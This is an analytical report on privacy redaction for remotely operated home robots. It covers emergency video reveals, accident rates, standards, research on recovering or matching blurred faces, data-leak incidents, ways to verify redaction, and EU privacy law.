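A single fault can also disable several protections if one computer finds people, draws the masks and controls the motors. Running the safety software on separate hardware reduces that risk. If the safety software fails, the service has to either stop the robot or give the operator clear video to take over. If faults automatically unmasked the video, a snooping operator or an intruder would have a reason to cause them. Stopping is the better default, with clear video reserved for emergencies.

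### Emergency reveal

An emergency reveal briefly lifts the redaction so that the operator can judge whether someone needs help. Mental-health wards in England use a similar system called LIO, which was named Oxevision until August 2025. An infrared camera monitors each patient's bedroom, and software alerts staff if, for instance, the patient has been in the bathroom for a long time. Oxford Health says staff then see a blurred picture of the bedroom for 15 seconds before the system cuts it off. A management rule allows no more than two views in succession. If staff still can't tell whether the patient is safe, they have to go and look.

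A robot service has nobody down the corridor. Its last step would be to call a neighbour, a relative or an ambulance. It also has to decide who can start a reveal:

| Who starts it | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The resident, by voice or button | She consents at that moment | Fails if she is unconscious, and exposes guests who haven't agreed |
| The robot's software, after an apparent fall | Works when she can't answer | Raises false alarms and misses some emergencies |
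| A relative chosen in advance | Keeps the decision away from the operator | May be asleep, or may be the person she wants privacy from |
| The operator | Can notice things that software misses | He gains the view that he is asking for |

The best arrangement is probably for the resident or the software to start a reveal, while the operator can only request one. The robot would first ask aloud whether the resident was all right, which exposes nothing. If she didn't answer, the operator would get 15 seconds of blurred video and then, if he still couldn't tell whether she was all right, 15 seconds of clear video. The robot's arms and legs should stay still throughout so that he can't search the room. If the software raised one false alarm a week and each led to a 15-second view, strangers would see the home for 13 minutes a year. That is far less than an unredacted hour every week, though some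 of the views would come at bad moments, such as when someone was lying on the bathroom floor to fix a pipe.

Software would still miss some emergencies. RDaSH, the health trust for Rotherham, Doncaster and South Humber, warns in its policy that its system raises no alert when a patient's pulse or breathing becomes abnormal or stops. A robot that detected only falls would also miss someone who lost consciousness in bed.

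RDaSH restricts access to authorised staff who have signed in, and requires them to record any incident they see in both the incident system and the patient's notes. A home service should log every reveal, including those in which the operator saw nothing wrong, because a snooping operator would produce many such reveals. The log should give the operator's name, the reason for the reveal, and the time and length of the view. The resident should get a copy straight away, and the operator should not be able to edit the log. Supervisors could then investigate anyone who asked for reveals much more often than their colleagues.

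Stop Oxevision, which campaigns against the hospital system, objects in an open letter that staff can watch an undressed patient without her knowing, whereas a nurse who checks in person knocks first. The group says that no controls prevent this abuse. It also quotes an earlier RDaSH policy under which staff were to note a patient's objection but not act on it. In another case it cites, staff were slow to go to a patient at risk because the danger looked slight on video. An operator who saw a resident sitting up after a fall could make the same mistake, so a reveal that looks reassuring should not cancel the call for help unless the resident confirms that she is well.

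An operator could also create the emergency himself, for example by knocking over a chair so that the software reports a crash. Recording his commands for the minute before each reveal would make this easier to detect.

### What the accident record can show

Nobody seems to have measured how often redaction leads an operator to hurt someone. Butler and colleagues say they did not study whether their filters led to accidental physical harm. The closest study is *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), which counted how often people drove a robot into walls but varied the controls, not the redaction. People found nearly all their targets with every set of controls, but they hit the walls least when they drove with a joystick and aimed the camera by turning their heads.

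The beach-ball experiment did count collisions under filters, but with objects on a course that had no people on it. Suppose, generously, that its 63 filtered drives count as a safety test without a serious accident. If the chance of an accident is p on each drive, the chance of 63 drives without one is (1 − p)⁶³. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/63) ≈ 4.6%

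Even if there were no accidents, the results would still be consistent with an accident on about one drive in 20 (5%). The same 21 people each did three filtered drives, so the drives were not fully independent. Counting each person only once raises this upper limit to about 13%.

Tau's chief executive told CBS News that the company plans to reach 1,000 cleanings a week by 2027. At that pace, a 5% accident rate would mean 50 serious accidents a week. If the company completed about 3,000 visits without a serious accident, which would take three weeks, it could put the upper limit on the rate at one in 1,000. A service would need about 47 weeks to detect reliably that redaction had doubled the rate from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, because it would need about 23,500 visits with redacted video and as many with unredacted video. Near misses and automatic stops happen more often than injuries,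 so tracking them would reveal a problem sooner.

Makers of humanoids told Mint that they knew of no humanoid that had seriously hurt or killed anyone. This is weak evidence of safety in homes, where few humanoids work so far. Mint also mentions a humanoid that kicked a small child during a performance in China.

### Safety standards

ISO 13482, from 2014, is the international standard for robots in homes. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed the standard's replacement as a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition covers physical contact between people and robots, and functional safety (whether protective systems work when needed). ISO is also preparing general requirements for service and industrial robots. *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft from April 2026, states that people of any age or ability may use a service robot.

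A separate standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover robots that fall if they lose power, but only industrial ones. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Carole Franklin, who leads standards development at the American trade association A3, said that humanoids are on the boundary between industrial and service robots, and that the committee is setting the new standard's scope to avoid overlap with ISO 13482. For a humanoid that cleans kitchens, protection against falls may therefore have to come from ISO 13482, the home standard.

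These standards are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them. California has no comprehensive rules for the commercial use of humanoids, according to a resolution quoted in KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. San Mateo County voted in August 2026 to draft a permit scheme, but the scheme's sponsor said he did not intend it to put guardrails on the technology.

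ISO's summary of the new home standard does not mention what a remote operator can see. A company could test a robot with an operator who sees clear video, then sell a service whose operators see blurred video. Safety tests should give operators the same view they will have in people's homes, and should include a child-sized dummy on the floor and a dummy hand beside the gripper.

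## Whether an operator or a machine can see past the redaction

Video detailed enough for safe work may also let a determined viewer learn what the resident wanted hidden. The viewer can use the robot's camera and hands to get a better look, run software that finds patterns people can't see, or combine the redacted picture with what he already knows about the home. These methods don't rely on missed detections, so they can succeed even when the redaction works as designed.

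### An operator who goes looking

In their experiment with the PR2 robot, Butler and colleagues had all 18 people do a task and then snoop. After using the robot to box objects with the clear, obscured or boxes-only view, each person took a quiz about what was on the table. The questions covered, for example, whether there was any medication, clothing or political literature, how certain the person was, and what any text said. Each person then controlled the robot again with the same objects and view, this time only to find out as much as possible before retaking the quiz.

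People pushed objects around to see their labels, brought them closer to the camera, and tested how rigid they were to find out which were fabric. They scored twice as high after snooping as after boxing with the clear view, but not significantly higher with the obscured or boxes-only views. Snoopers also scored significantly lower with the obscured view than with the clear one. One 25-year-old man could recognise a box and a book by their shapes but "couldn't get any details".

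Everyone snooped second, after seeing the objects and the questions, so some of the doubling with the clear view probably came from knowing what to look for. The other two results are more reassuring because people gained little through the filters even though they knew the questions.

The experiment is still weak evidence about what a practised insider could see. With 18 people, it would have missed a gain of half a standard deviation about half the time. The average could also hide one person who was unusually good at snooping. If one operator in 20 had a talent for reading superpixels, a group of 18 would include none of them 40% of the time (0.95¹⁸). The participants were beginners with a few minutes at one table, whereas an operator who cleaned the same flat for an hour a week would have about 50 hours a year to learn what each blurred shape was.

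How much an insider could gain depends on the filter. If software divides every frame into the same number of superpixels, an object held close to the camera covers more of them and shows more detail. A plain box looks the same from 10 centimetres as from 2 metres, so even a practised operator can't read text through it. The boxes-only result therefore probably holds for insiders too, at least for text. The obscured-view result supports only the narrower claim that the filter stops a beginner from learning much in a few minutes.

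An operator who snoops by making the robot lift a letter towards the camera has to send commands to do it, and a service could compare those commands with the job the resident booked. Running software on a recording to see past the redaction leaves no such trace, because it does not require moving the robot.

### Recovering, inventing and matching

Software can get a face or a name from a redacted picture in different ways, and a filter that stops one may not stop another. In recovery, the software works out details that the redaction disguised but did not remove. In invention, it fills the gap with made-up details that look natural there. In matching, it compares the unrestored picture with known people or things and picks the closest.

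Pixelation would replace four neighbouring pixels with brightness 10, 50, 90 and 130 with their average, 70. Any four values that add up to 280 would produce the same block, so no software can recover the original values from the block alone. A blur also averages pixels, but it calculates a separate average for each pixel from overlapping areas. This produces as many numbers as there were originally, and software that uses the blur's formula can often approximate the original values from them. An opaque fill retains no information about the brightness of the pixels it covers.

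Software can invent a sharp picture from a pixelated one, but the convincing face it produces may belong to nobody. Even when the original image cannot be recovered, an operator or a machine can still identify someone by comparing the pixelated image with people who might be in it. If four people live in a flat and only one has white hair, a pale block at the top of a pixelated head is enough to identify him.

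### Blurred and pixelated faces

In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) showed that software can identify blurred faces that people cannot. Designers had usually judged face blurring by whether people could recognise the result, so their test was too weak. The researchers trained neural networks on redacted pictures of known people, then tested them on new redacted pictures of the same people. For 530 celebrities with pixelated faces, the software's first guess was right 57.6% of the time, compared with 75.5% for clear pictures and 0.19% for random guessing. For 40 people whose faces YouTube's own tool had blurred, it was right 57.8% of the time, although the researchers could not identify any of those faces by eye.

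In the celebrity test, each square of the pixelation was 16 pixels wide, but a face still contained 14 by 14 squares. In a 16 by 16 picture of a whole room, a face may be only a pixel or two wide. In the group of 40, however, accuracy was 96% with faces reduced to about 6 by 7 squares, and a face 40 centimetres from the camera is about that wide in a 32 by 32 view. A robot's pictures would be harder to match than the test pictures, which were portraits that filled the frame, but a 32 by 32 view still may not protect a resident at close range from software that has her photograph.

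These networks matched faces without recovering them. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, attempted recovery as well. The researchers, who work at Meta, showed that common blurring programs leave enough information to reverse much of the blur. For ethical reasons, they did not measure whether the restored pictures identified real people. They measured how often software could read digits and number plates before and after the reversal:

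| Redaction | House-number digits, before | After | Number-plate characters, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 57% | 84% | 35% | 88% |
| Stronger blur | 30% | 55% | 26% | 60% |
| Pixelation to 4 by 4 blocks | 26% | 26% | 25% | 25% |

The software scored 20% on digits and 22% on plates even when a single flat colour replaced the whole picture, so the pixelated versions revealed little. But when Mahloujifar and colleagues trained software on labelled examples of the same pixelation, it read 55% of the pixelated house-number digits and 84% of neater handwritten ones. Pixelation that prevents software from recovering the original image can therefore still fail against software that matches it to known examples, especially when there are only ten possible answers.

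The recovery method needs the exact blurring program, its settings and the outline of the blurred area. An outsider might have to guess these, but an employee of the robot company could know them. The researchers allowed for the rounding that blurring programs do, but not for video compression, which discards more detail and probably makes recovery harder. A service can avoid the risk by covering faces and documents with an opaque fill. The operator would lose little, since he can't read a well-blurred letter either, though with blurring he may still see someone shake their head.

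Huang and colleagues found clear signs that software invents details when it enlarges 16 by 16 pixel pictures. Of the six methods they compared in detail, the one whose results most resembled natural photographs matched the originals least closely, pixel by pixel. They explain that software pushed towards realism at this resolution adds plausible details that need not match the scene. Such details don't expose the resident, but they could harm somebody else, for example if a snooping operator mistook an invented face for a real neighbour's.

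The vision-language model that judged the pictures found nothing readable at 16 by 16, even after enlargement. At 32 by 32, before enlargement, it found readable private information in 48% of the pictures of faces and 31% of those of passports, but in none of the private chats. Faces were harder to hide than small text. The 16 by 16 result is good evidence against recovery, but the test judged only single pictures and did not try to match the faces with photographs of known people. As a robot moves, each coarse frame averages slightly different patches of the same scene, so a recording contains more detail than any one frame.

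*HYDRO* (2026) warns that a synthetic face generated from the original may also retain identifiable traces that other software can exploit. Its own method adds random noise, and it argues that nobody could reverse the process exactly without knowing that noise. Even if nobody can recover the original face exactly, the synthetic face could still resemble it closely enough to be matched to it.

### People without visible faces

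Even when a person's face is completely covered, software can sometimes identify them from what remains visible. *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media* (Oh, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) tested how well software could identify about 600 people in photographs from Flickr albums, using about ten labelled photographs of each person. When the labelled and new photographs came from the same event, the software was right 86% of the time with heads visible and 71% with every head blacked out. When they came from different days, blacking out the heads reduced accuracy from 51% to 24%, which was still 12 times as good as guessing.

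Clothes probably explain much of the gap between the two results, along with the setting and the light. A cleaning visit is like a single event, so if the software misses a guest's face once, the operator can identify her by her jumper for the rest of the hour. On a later visit she may wear something else, so the operator has fewer clues to who she is.

An opaque mask or a silhouette hides a person's clothing but can still show their gait, the way they walk. *MIRAGE* (2026), which describes a system for hiding bystanders from smart glasses, notes that even replacing the whole body can preserve gait if the new figure copies the original pose. It also treats the pose, the scene and the accompanying data as sensitive, because the program that draws the replacement receives all of them. Researchers are working on ways to disguise gait, such as *GaitProtector* (2026), which tries to make one person's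 walk pass for another's. A service could use such a method on stored recordings, but a live operator needs to see where a resident's feet really are.

Depth images leave out colour and print but record body shape directly. A person's build and skeleton look much the same in any light and, up to a point, in any clothes, so researchers use depth to recognise people when colour is unreliable (*Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization*, 2026).

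The strongest evidence comes from a contest that Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas (2026) describe in *ICPR 2026 Competition on Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification*. Four ceiling cameras recorded 86 people in colour and depth as they walked along a short path and over a stepladder. Each person was in view of each camera for 2 to 3 seconds at a time. The entrants' software took one recording and ranked the others by how likely they were to show the same person. The table shows how often the top-ranked recording showed the right person.

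| Recordings to match | Best entry | Median entry |
|---|---|---|
| Colour with colour | 100% | 92% |
| Depth with depth | 98.9% | 31% |
| Colour with depth | 99.8% | 9% |

The median shows that most teams found it hard to identify people from depth. The best entry matters more for privacy, because it shows how much identifying information the depth images contain and because other people can copy its method. The last row is the most worrying for a household, because someone with a colour recording of a guest made elsewhere might be able to find the same guest in a robot's depth images. Delécluse and colleagues conclude that depth improves privacy but doesn't guarantee it when such links are possible.

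A robot would probably do worse than the contest winners. The test set was small, and people walked the same path past fixed cameras, probably in the same clothes each time. In a home, people sit, carry laundry and disappear behind furniture. But a robot sees them from the front or side for much longer than 3 seconds.

This is consistent with the good privacy results for depth in robot navigation. In their depth-only work, Huang and colleagues define the threat as readable text and personal appearance. Depth does remove text, such as the print on a bank statement, but it is much less effective at hiding a person's identity.

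### What a floor map gives away

A robot's data can identify a home even if it contains no pictures. Xu and Ayday studied data that a robot might send to outside software after processing its camera images itself. They compared three maps of the floor, none of which named any objects. The metric map gives positions and distances at their true scale. The normalized map keeps the shape of the free floor but removes its true size and position. The topological map shows only which places connect to each other.

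Their main test used AI2-THOR, a set of 120 simulated household scenes of four room types. They developed the attacks on 100 scenes and kept 20 for the final test. With each map, the robot completed all 1,000 test journeys by equally short routes. To measure linkability, they deleted some features from a copy of each map and added noise to the copy's numbers. They then used software to try to match the copy to one of the 20 originals. They repeated the test with 20 computer-generated houses from another collection, ProcTHOR.

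| Map | Matched correctly, AI2-THOR | Matched correctly, ProcTHOR |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 97% | 100% |
| Normalized | 53% | 57% |
| Topological | 78% | 50% |
| Random guess | 5% | 5% |

In the first set, the topological map was easier to match than the normalized one, although it contained less explicit information. The pattern of connections can itself identify a home. In the second set, the normalized map was easier to match, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. A designer therefore can't assume that a more abstract map is safer, and has to test each kind of map on homes like those it will show.

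The result also depends on how strong the attack is. Xu and Ayday tested whether the metric map revealed the presence of sensitive objects, scoring each attack from 0 to 1. An attack that used only part of the map scored 0.405, slightly worse than always giving the most common answer (0.444). One that used the whole layout scored 0.928, so a company that had run only the weaker attack would have wrongly thought the map harmless.

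Xu and Ayday also tested plain boxes, which is relevant to the boxes-only view. Software could often tell which of 92 kinds of object an unlabelled box contained from the box's exact position and size. It scored 0.704, while always giving the most common answer scored almost zero. Rounding the measurements lowered the score to 0.556 but made collision checks less accurate. Boxes may reveal less in real homes, where objects of the same kind, such as kettles, can vary more than they do in a simulator.

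In the linkability test, the software matched altered copies of the same map, not new maps from a second visit after somebody had moved the sofa or closed a door. It also chose from only 20 homes, and matching would be much harder among all the flats in a city, many of which share a floor plan. Both simplifications probably make the percentages too high. But Xu and Ayday used no physical robots, and they did not test what an attacker could learn by combining several maps, or maps with other data from the same home, which could make matching easier. The percentages are best used to compare maps, not to estimate the chance that a stranger could find a particular home.

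### Many visits to a known address

A cleaning service usually doesn't need to match the video to a home, because it already has the customer's name and address in order to send the robot. The operator needs neither, so the service could give him only a visit number, although one unmasked envelope in the video would show him both.

Someone who knows the address has the short list of candidates needed to identify a redacted person. A household may have four members, and telling them apart is much easier than telling 530 celebrities apart. A silhouette's height might be enough. Redaction therefore can't do much to hide which resident is in the room. It can still hide what a resident's letters say or whether she is dressed, and it protects guests better because they could be almost anyone.

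That protection weakens over repeated visits. Suppose a guest could be any of 200 people, and each visit gives evidence, such as height or gait, that fits the right person three times as well as it fits anyone else. After five visits, the odds in her favour have grown by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. If all 200 were equally likely at first, the probability for the right person is now

243 / (243 + 199) ≈ 55%.

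After eight visits it is about 97%. Real evidence would accumulate more slowly, because a second look at the same walk adds less than the first. Still, a year of sessions may reveal a lot even if each one reveals almost nothing.

Failures add up in the same way. If each visit has a 1% chance of revealing a regular guest's identity, the chance of revealing it at least once in 50 visits is about 40%. Some facts also stay useful after a single exposure. An operator who has read the name on a pill bottle once can recognise the bottle through a blur later.

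Several visits can also reveal a routine without showing anyone's face. An operator might see the outline of an expensive computer and learn that the flat is usually empty after the Thursday visit. If he also knows the address, he has much of what a burglar would want. Masking only the contents of the screen doesn't prevent this.

A service could rotate operators between visits. With 50 visits shared among 25 operators, each would see the home twice on average, so none would learn much about its routine. But 25 strangers would have seen the home instead of one, and a guest would be more likely to be seen by an operator who knows her. Rotation also wouldn't protect stored recordings, which would still keep all 50 visits together.

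Redacted recordings become less safe as software improves. If a company blurred its archive in 2016 so that nobody could recognise the faces by eye, newer software might now partly restore the pictures. Strengthening the filter later doesn't protect copies that have already left the company. Deleting redacted video after a few weeks would limit both this risk and the build-up of evidence over many visits.

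### How each redaction holds up

The table assumes that the software hides everything its designers intended and that the viewer can't reach the original video. The accidental viewer is an honest operator doing their job. The recognition system has a recording, plenty of time and pictures of likely candidates. Entries for combinations that no experiment has tested are judgements based on the results above.

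| Redaction | Accidental viewer | Snooping operator | Recognition system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred face | Hides a stranger's identity | Weak if he knows the person's build or clothes | Weak: software may partly reverse the blur or match the body |
| Opaque box over the face | Hides a stranger's identity | Weak if he knows the person's build or clothes | Protects the face, but clothes and body can still match |
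| Synthetic face | Hides a stranger's identity | Weak if he knows the person's build or clothes | Uncertain: traces of the real face may remain |
| Opaque body mask or silhouette | Hides face, skin and clothes | Shows height, movement and routine | Uncertain: outline and gait may match |
| Person painted out | Hides that anyone is there | Shadows or moving objects may give the person away | Strong where the mask is complete |
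| Opaque mask over a letter or screen | Hides the text | Strong if the mask follows the object as it moves | Strong for text, weaker for the kind of object |
| Blur over the whole picture | Hides small text | Weak at close range | Weak: software may partly reverse it |
| Superpixels with altered colours | Hides most text | Resisted 18 beginners; untested against insiders | Untested |
| Picture of 16 by 16 pixels | Hides faces and text | Strong for text; large objects stay guessable | No readable detail recovered; matching untested |
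| Depth image | Hides print and screens | Shows people's build and the room's layout | Strong for text, weak for identity |
| Plain boxes | Hides nearly everything except position and size | Resisted 18 beginners; probably strong for text | Sizes can reveal kinds of object |
| Closed door | Hides the room | Strong if the robot can't open it | Strong: there is no picture of the room |

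## Where redaction runs and who still gets the original video

Even an opaque mask hides nothing from someone who can open the original video. How many people can open it depends largely on where the redaction happens. A company can redact in the camera, on the robot's computer, on its own server, in the operator's viewing software, or only in the copies it stores. Redacting later lets the company use slower, more thorough software, but by then more people and machines have handled the original.

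### Five places to redact

| Where redaction happens | Who could still get the original | What a stolen operator password opens | What a changed setting or update could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens or sensor | Nobody, if the hardware can't capture more | Coarse or blocked video | Nothing, unless the sensor has a sharper mode |
| Robot's computer | Anyone who controls the robot's software, including the company | Redacted video | Redaction of all future video from that robot |
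| Company server | The same people, plus server staff, the hosting firm and intruders | Redacted video | Redaction for every customer at once |
| Operator's software | All of these, plus the operator | Possibly the original live video | Redaction at that operator's station |
| Stored copies only | All of these, with no effort needed from the operator | The original live video | Redaction of new copies, and of old ones if the originals still exist |

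Only hardware can prevent a detailed original video from existing. A sensor with 32 by 32 pixels records no finer detail, and a camera with an opaque cover over its lens records nothing. A lens fixed out of focus protects less, because software can partly reverse the blur. Many ordinary sensors can combine neighbouring pixels to produce a low-resolution picture, but an update could switch them back to full resolution.

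A hardware limit also takes detail away from the robot and from any model the company trains on the video. One compromise would be a depth sensor for avoiding people, a low-resolution colour camera for the operator, and a high-resolution camera behind a cover that a resident slides open by hand. The cover would be manual because software could open a motorised one.

When the robot's computer redacts the video, the original stays in its memory for a fraction of a second. If the robot then discards it, an intruder who later breaks into the computer can't see earlier video, but could start recording from then on. If the robot saves an hour of original video in case of faults, someone who steals the robot may get that hour. An owner's password may be more dangerous than an operator's, because the owner's app may let the user turn the blur off.

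A company server can run larger and more accurate detectors than a robot can. But the server has to decrypt the video to redact it, so the company can't use end-to-end encryption, in which only the robot and the operator's station have the keys. Residents also can't tell if someone changes the server's settings and removes the blur, because the robot behaves as before and sends the same data.

If the operator's own software applies the blur, the operator could copy the video before it is blurred, or open the stream in another program. Limiting live video to stations inside one building, as Tau does, would make a stolen password less useful, because the thief would also need to get into the building or its network.

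Redacting only the stored copies still lets the operator see the original video, but it can protect residents from the larger number of people who handle the recordings afterwards. The redaction also has to cover backups.

### Two streams from one camera

A company can redact the operator's video on the robot and still upload the original separately. Developers want the original for training because a robot working by itself will see unredacted video. If an operator breaks a glass and blames the redaction, an engineer needs the original to check whether the glass was covered. An insurer may also ask for the original after an injury.

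Improving the redaction also requires the original video, because someone has to look at the faces the detector missed and mark them before it can be trained on them. Engineers therefore most want to collect the frames where the blur failed, which are often those a resident would least like them to see.

When a system keeps the original video stream alongside the redacted one, redaction protects the resident only from the operator. A labelling contractor, an engineer or an intruder in the archive can still see her without the blur. She could easily miss this, because a demonstration of the operator's view would be accurate and reassuring but would not show her the original video.

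A company can keep only a small part of the second stream. If the robot holds the last 60 seconds of original video and saves them only when something goes wrong, an hour-long visit with two faults would leave two minutes of original video. The company could also ask permission before collecting even that. According to the *Spot Privacy Notice*, the performance data Boston Dynamics collects from its four-legged robot excludes images, audio and detailed point clouds, and customers have to take action to send them. Most people don't change default settings, so requiring customers to opt in probably protects more homes than letting them opt out.

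### What Tau and 1X disclose

Tau has no redacted stream, so everyone with access to its footage sees the original video, including the operator, supervisors, support staff, engineers and contractors. The labelling contractor has view-only access and can't download files, but its staff could still photograph a screen.

Customers can't have the cleaning without the recording. They can ask Tau to delete the footage, ideally soon after the visit, before the company trains a model on it. Closing an account doesn't end Tau's right to use the footage, because the terms grant it a perpetual, worldwide licence, The Gadgeteer found. Tau also uses the video to write a service record of what the robot cleaned, how long it took and what went wrong. Even without pictures, these records could reveal that a customer has had her bathroom cleaned every Thursday. Tau keeps them for seven years, KTVU reported.

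1X has published less about NEO's video. In the FAQ that TechRadar quoted, the company says it uses data from real tasks to improve NEO's "base intelligence" and safety, and that it doesn't sell this data or use it to build a profile of the owner. In the quoted passage, 1X doesn't say whether it would still keep video from an owner who opted out of training, for example to investigate a fault.

1X's contracts don't settle who can open the original video or how long the company keeps it, either. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require buyers to accept the company's privacy policy, which doesn't cover the robot's video. Buyers see the Terms of Sale only at purchase. They can cancel for a full refund until 14 days after 1X invites them to order, so they can look for answers before then.

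### People who saw inside homes

In 2020, development versions of iRobot's Roomba J7 vacuum cleaner photographed a woman on the toilet and a young child. PetaPixel's *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet* (2022) summarizes an MIT Technology Review investigation, which found that the pictures went from the homes to iRobot's servers and then to Scale AI, a company that hires people around the world to label training data. Workers in Venezuela posted some of them in private groups on Facebook and the chat service Discord.

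A follow-up, MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023), reports that at least 15 images were shared. The labellers could see people's faces. iRobot replied that the pictures came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, not from customers. It also ended its contract with Scale AI.

Nearly a dozen people who had collected data for iRobot then came forward. The agreements they shared allowed the company to use their images for machine learning, but did not state that people would look at the images. iRobot had promised to bind its suppliers to "strict confidentiality", but the workers still took and posted screenshots. The company had also encouraged testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the rooms where the robot worked. That is hard when a robot moves around a home for weeks,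 and a tester can't consent for everyone who lives there.

No operator was steering these vacuums, so redacting an operator's view would have protected nobody. Redacting the video on the robot might have protected people, and the labellers could usually have worked without seeing faces, since their job was to mark objects for the vacuum to recognise.

In the second case, redaction reportedly did not always work. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers *Svenska Dagbladet* and *Göteborgs-Posten* reported on workers in Nairobi who reviewed video from Meta's smart glasses for Sama, a company that labelled data for Meta. The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* relays the workers' descriptions of people leaving the bathroom naked, changing clothes or having sex, and of bank cards that the wearer had filmed by accident.

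Former Meta employees told the newspapers that software blurs faces in the material sent for labelling. The workers in Nairobi said faces were sometimes visible anyway, and one former employee agreed that the software sometimes misses faces, especially in difficult light. That fits Raina and colleagues' finding that the recall of Meta's EgoBlur fell in poor light, although the newspapers didn't name the software that failed.

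A Meta spokesperson confirmed to reporters that contractors sometimes review what people share with Meta AI, and said the data is "first filtered to protect people's privacy", according to Gioino (2026), in *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses*. The evidence that the blurring failed comes from the workers and the former employee, and nobody has published a failure rate. Blurring every face perfectly would still have left the naked bodies and bank cards visible.

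Sama controlled its workers more tightly than Scale AI apparently controlled the Venezuelan labellers. It had cameras throughout its offices, banned personal phones and made the workers sign non-disclosure agreements. Such rules can keep pictures from leaving the building, but the workers still see them. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reported that Meta later ended its contract with Sama, and that 1,108 workers got six days' notice. A resident who worries about reviewers may also want to know whether the reviewers can report a privacy problem without losing their jobs.

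### Checking a claim of on-robot redaction

A resident can't tell by watching a robot whether it blurs faces before sending video. Meta's glasses are again the nearest test case. Meta said that when a wearer asks the AI assistant about something in view, the glasses replace any faces in the picture with a flat oval or rectangle before sending it to Meta's servers.

The Dutch consumer association Consumentenbond tested this and took the results to court. Kulche (2026), in *Camerabril stuurt ongefilterde foto's naar Meta*, writes that sharp faces reached Meta's servers, with no sign that the glasses had covered them. Meta had repeated its claim at a hearing in Amsterdam on 26 November. Meta denies processing data unlawfully, and the court should rule by 24 December, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric features in smart glasses could trigger AI Act rules*. Kulche doesn't describe the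 test method, so others can't repeat the test from his account. Still, the case is a good reason not to accept a company's description of on-device redaction without an outside test.

**Inspecting traffic.** Anyone who controls the home's Wi-Fi can see where a robot sends data, when and how much. The Dutch data protection authority found one pair of camera glasses sending data to China although the app's privacy statement named Singapore, as the anoni.net community reports in *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026). The amount of data can be revealing too. A 32 by 32 pixel colour view at 30 frames a second, with 3 bytes per pixel and no compression, comes to

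32 × 32 × 3 × 30 × 3,600 ≈ 332 megabytes an hour.

Sharp video compressed to 5 megabits a second takes about 2,250 megabytes an hour. If a robot is supposed to send only the coarse view but uploads 2,000 megabytes in an hour, it is sending something else as well. The tester should keep measuring for several days, because the robot could save the original video and upload it overnight.

Traffic volume is much less useful for checking a face blur, because an otherwise sharp frame with one blurred face is about as large as the original. Encryption hides the picture itself, so to see it a tester needs the keys or a way to read the data inside the robot before encryption.

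A company can digitally sign its software and set the robot to run only software with a valid signature. This keeps out an intruder's version, but the signature proves only that the software came from the company, not that it blurs faces. To verify the blurring, an auditor has to read the source code, build the program from it and check that the result is identical to what the company distributes. A security chip in the robot can then report which version is running.

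The auditor has to repeat the work after every update. In June 2026, WIRED found an unreleased face-recognition system in the phone app for Meta's glasses, and parts of it had been there since January. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reported that Meta removed the code the next day. The app was on more than 50 million phones, so researchers could easily get a copy to examine. Software that runs only on a company's own robots and servers would be much harder for them to examine.

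**Access logs.** A log of everyone who opens the original video is useful only if the company can't quietly edit it. Each entry can include a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous hash:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing or deleting an old entry changes every hash after it. If the company sends the resident the latest hash after each visit, she can prove it if the company later rewrites the log. The method can't reveal an engineer who copied the video through a route the log didn't cover.

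An independent laboratory could test the redaction by buying a robot anonymously, staging scenes with faces and letters, and comparing the camera's output with the video that leaves the robot. To show with 95% confidence that redaction fails in fewer than 1% of scenes, the laboratory would need about 300 separate scenes without a failure, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Three hundred frames of the same person crossing a room would not be enough, because they are too alike.

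The Dutch authority's tests show that buying and trying products can uncover faults without access to the code. Manufacturers had said their glasses could not record with the indicator light covered, but five of the six pairs tested did. Biometric Update's *Dutch tests find smart glasses privacy safeguards fail in practice* adds that weaknesses in several pairs could let someone nearby reach the recordings or operate the camera. Blurring on a server would not protect against such an attacker, who would take the video from the device itself.

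Traffic inspection is the easiest of these checks to start with, but only comparing frames before and after redaction can show that a face blur works. 1X's privacy policy and pre-order terms don't offer owners an access log or the results of such a comparison.

### The law on redacted video

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. Video remains personal data as long as the company or anyone else could identify the people in it by means they are reasonably likely to use, including combining it with other information. Blurred video can easily meet this test, because the company knows the customer's address and may hold the original recording, and software may recognise a guest by her build or gait.

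A company that blurs its archive may still need a legal basis for keeping it, and residents and guests may still have rights to see it or have it deleted. The GDPR exempts people's purely personal or household activities, but that exemption doesn't automatically cover a manufacturer or an AI provider. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, made that point about smart glasses in October 2026. It added that companies responsible for the processing can't pass their legal duties on to consumers. By the same reasoning, a robot company probably couldn't leave the robot's owner to deal with a guest's rights.

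EU governments support changes that would explicitly recognise a company's "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI on personal data and would remove an unconditional right to object, according to *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026). The changes are not yet law, but they could make it easier for a robot company to justify keeping an unredacted training stream alongside the operator's redacted one.

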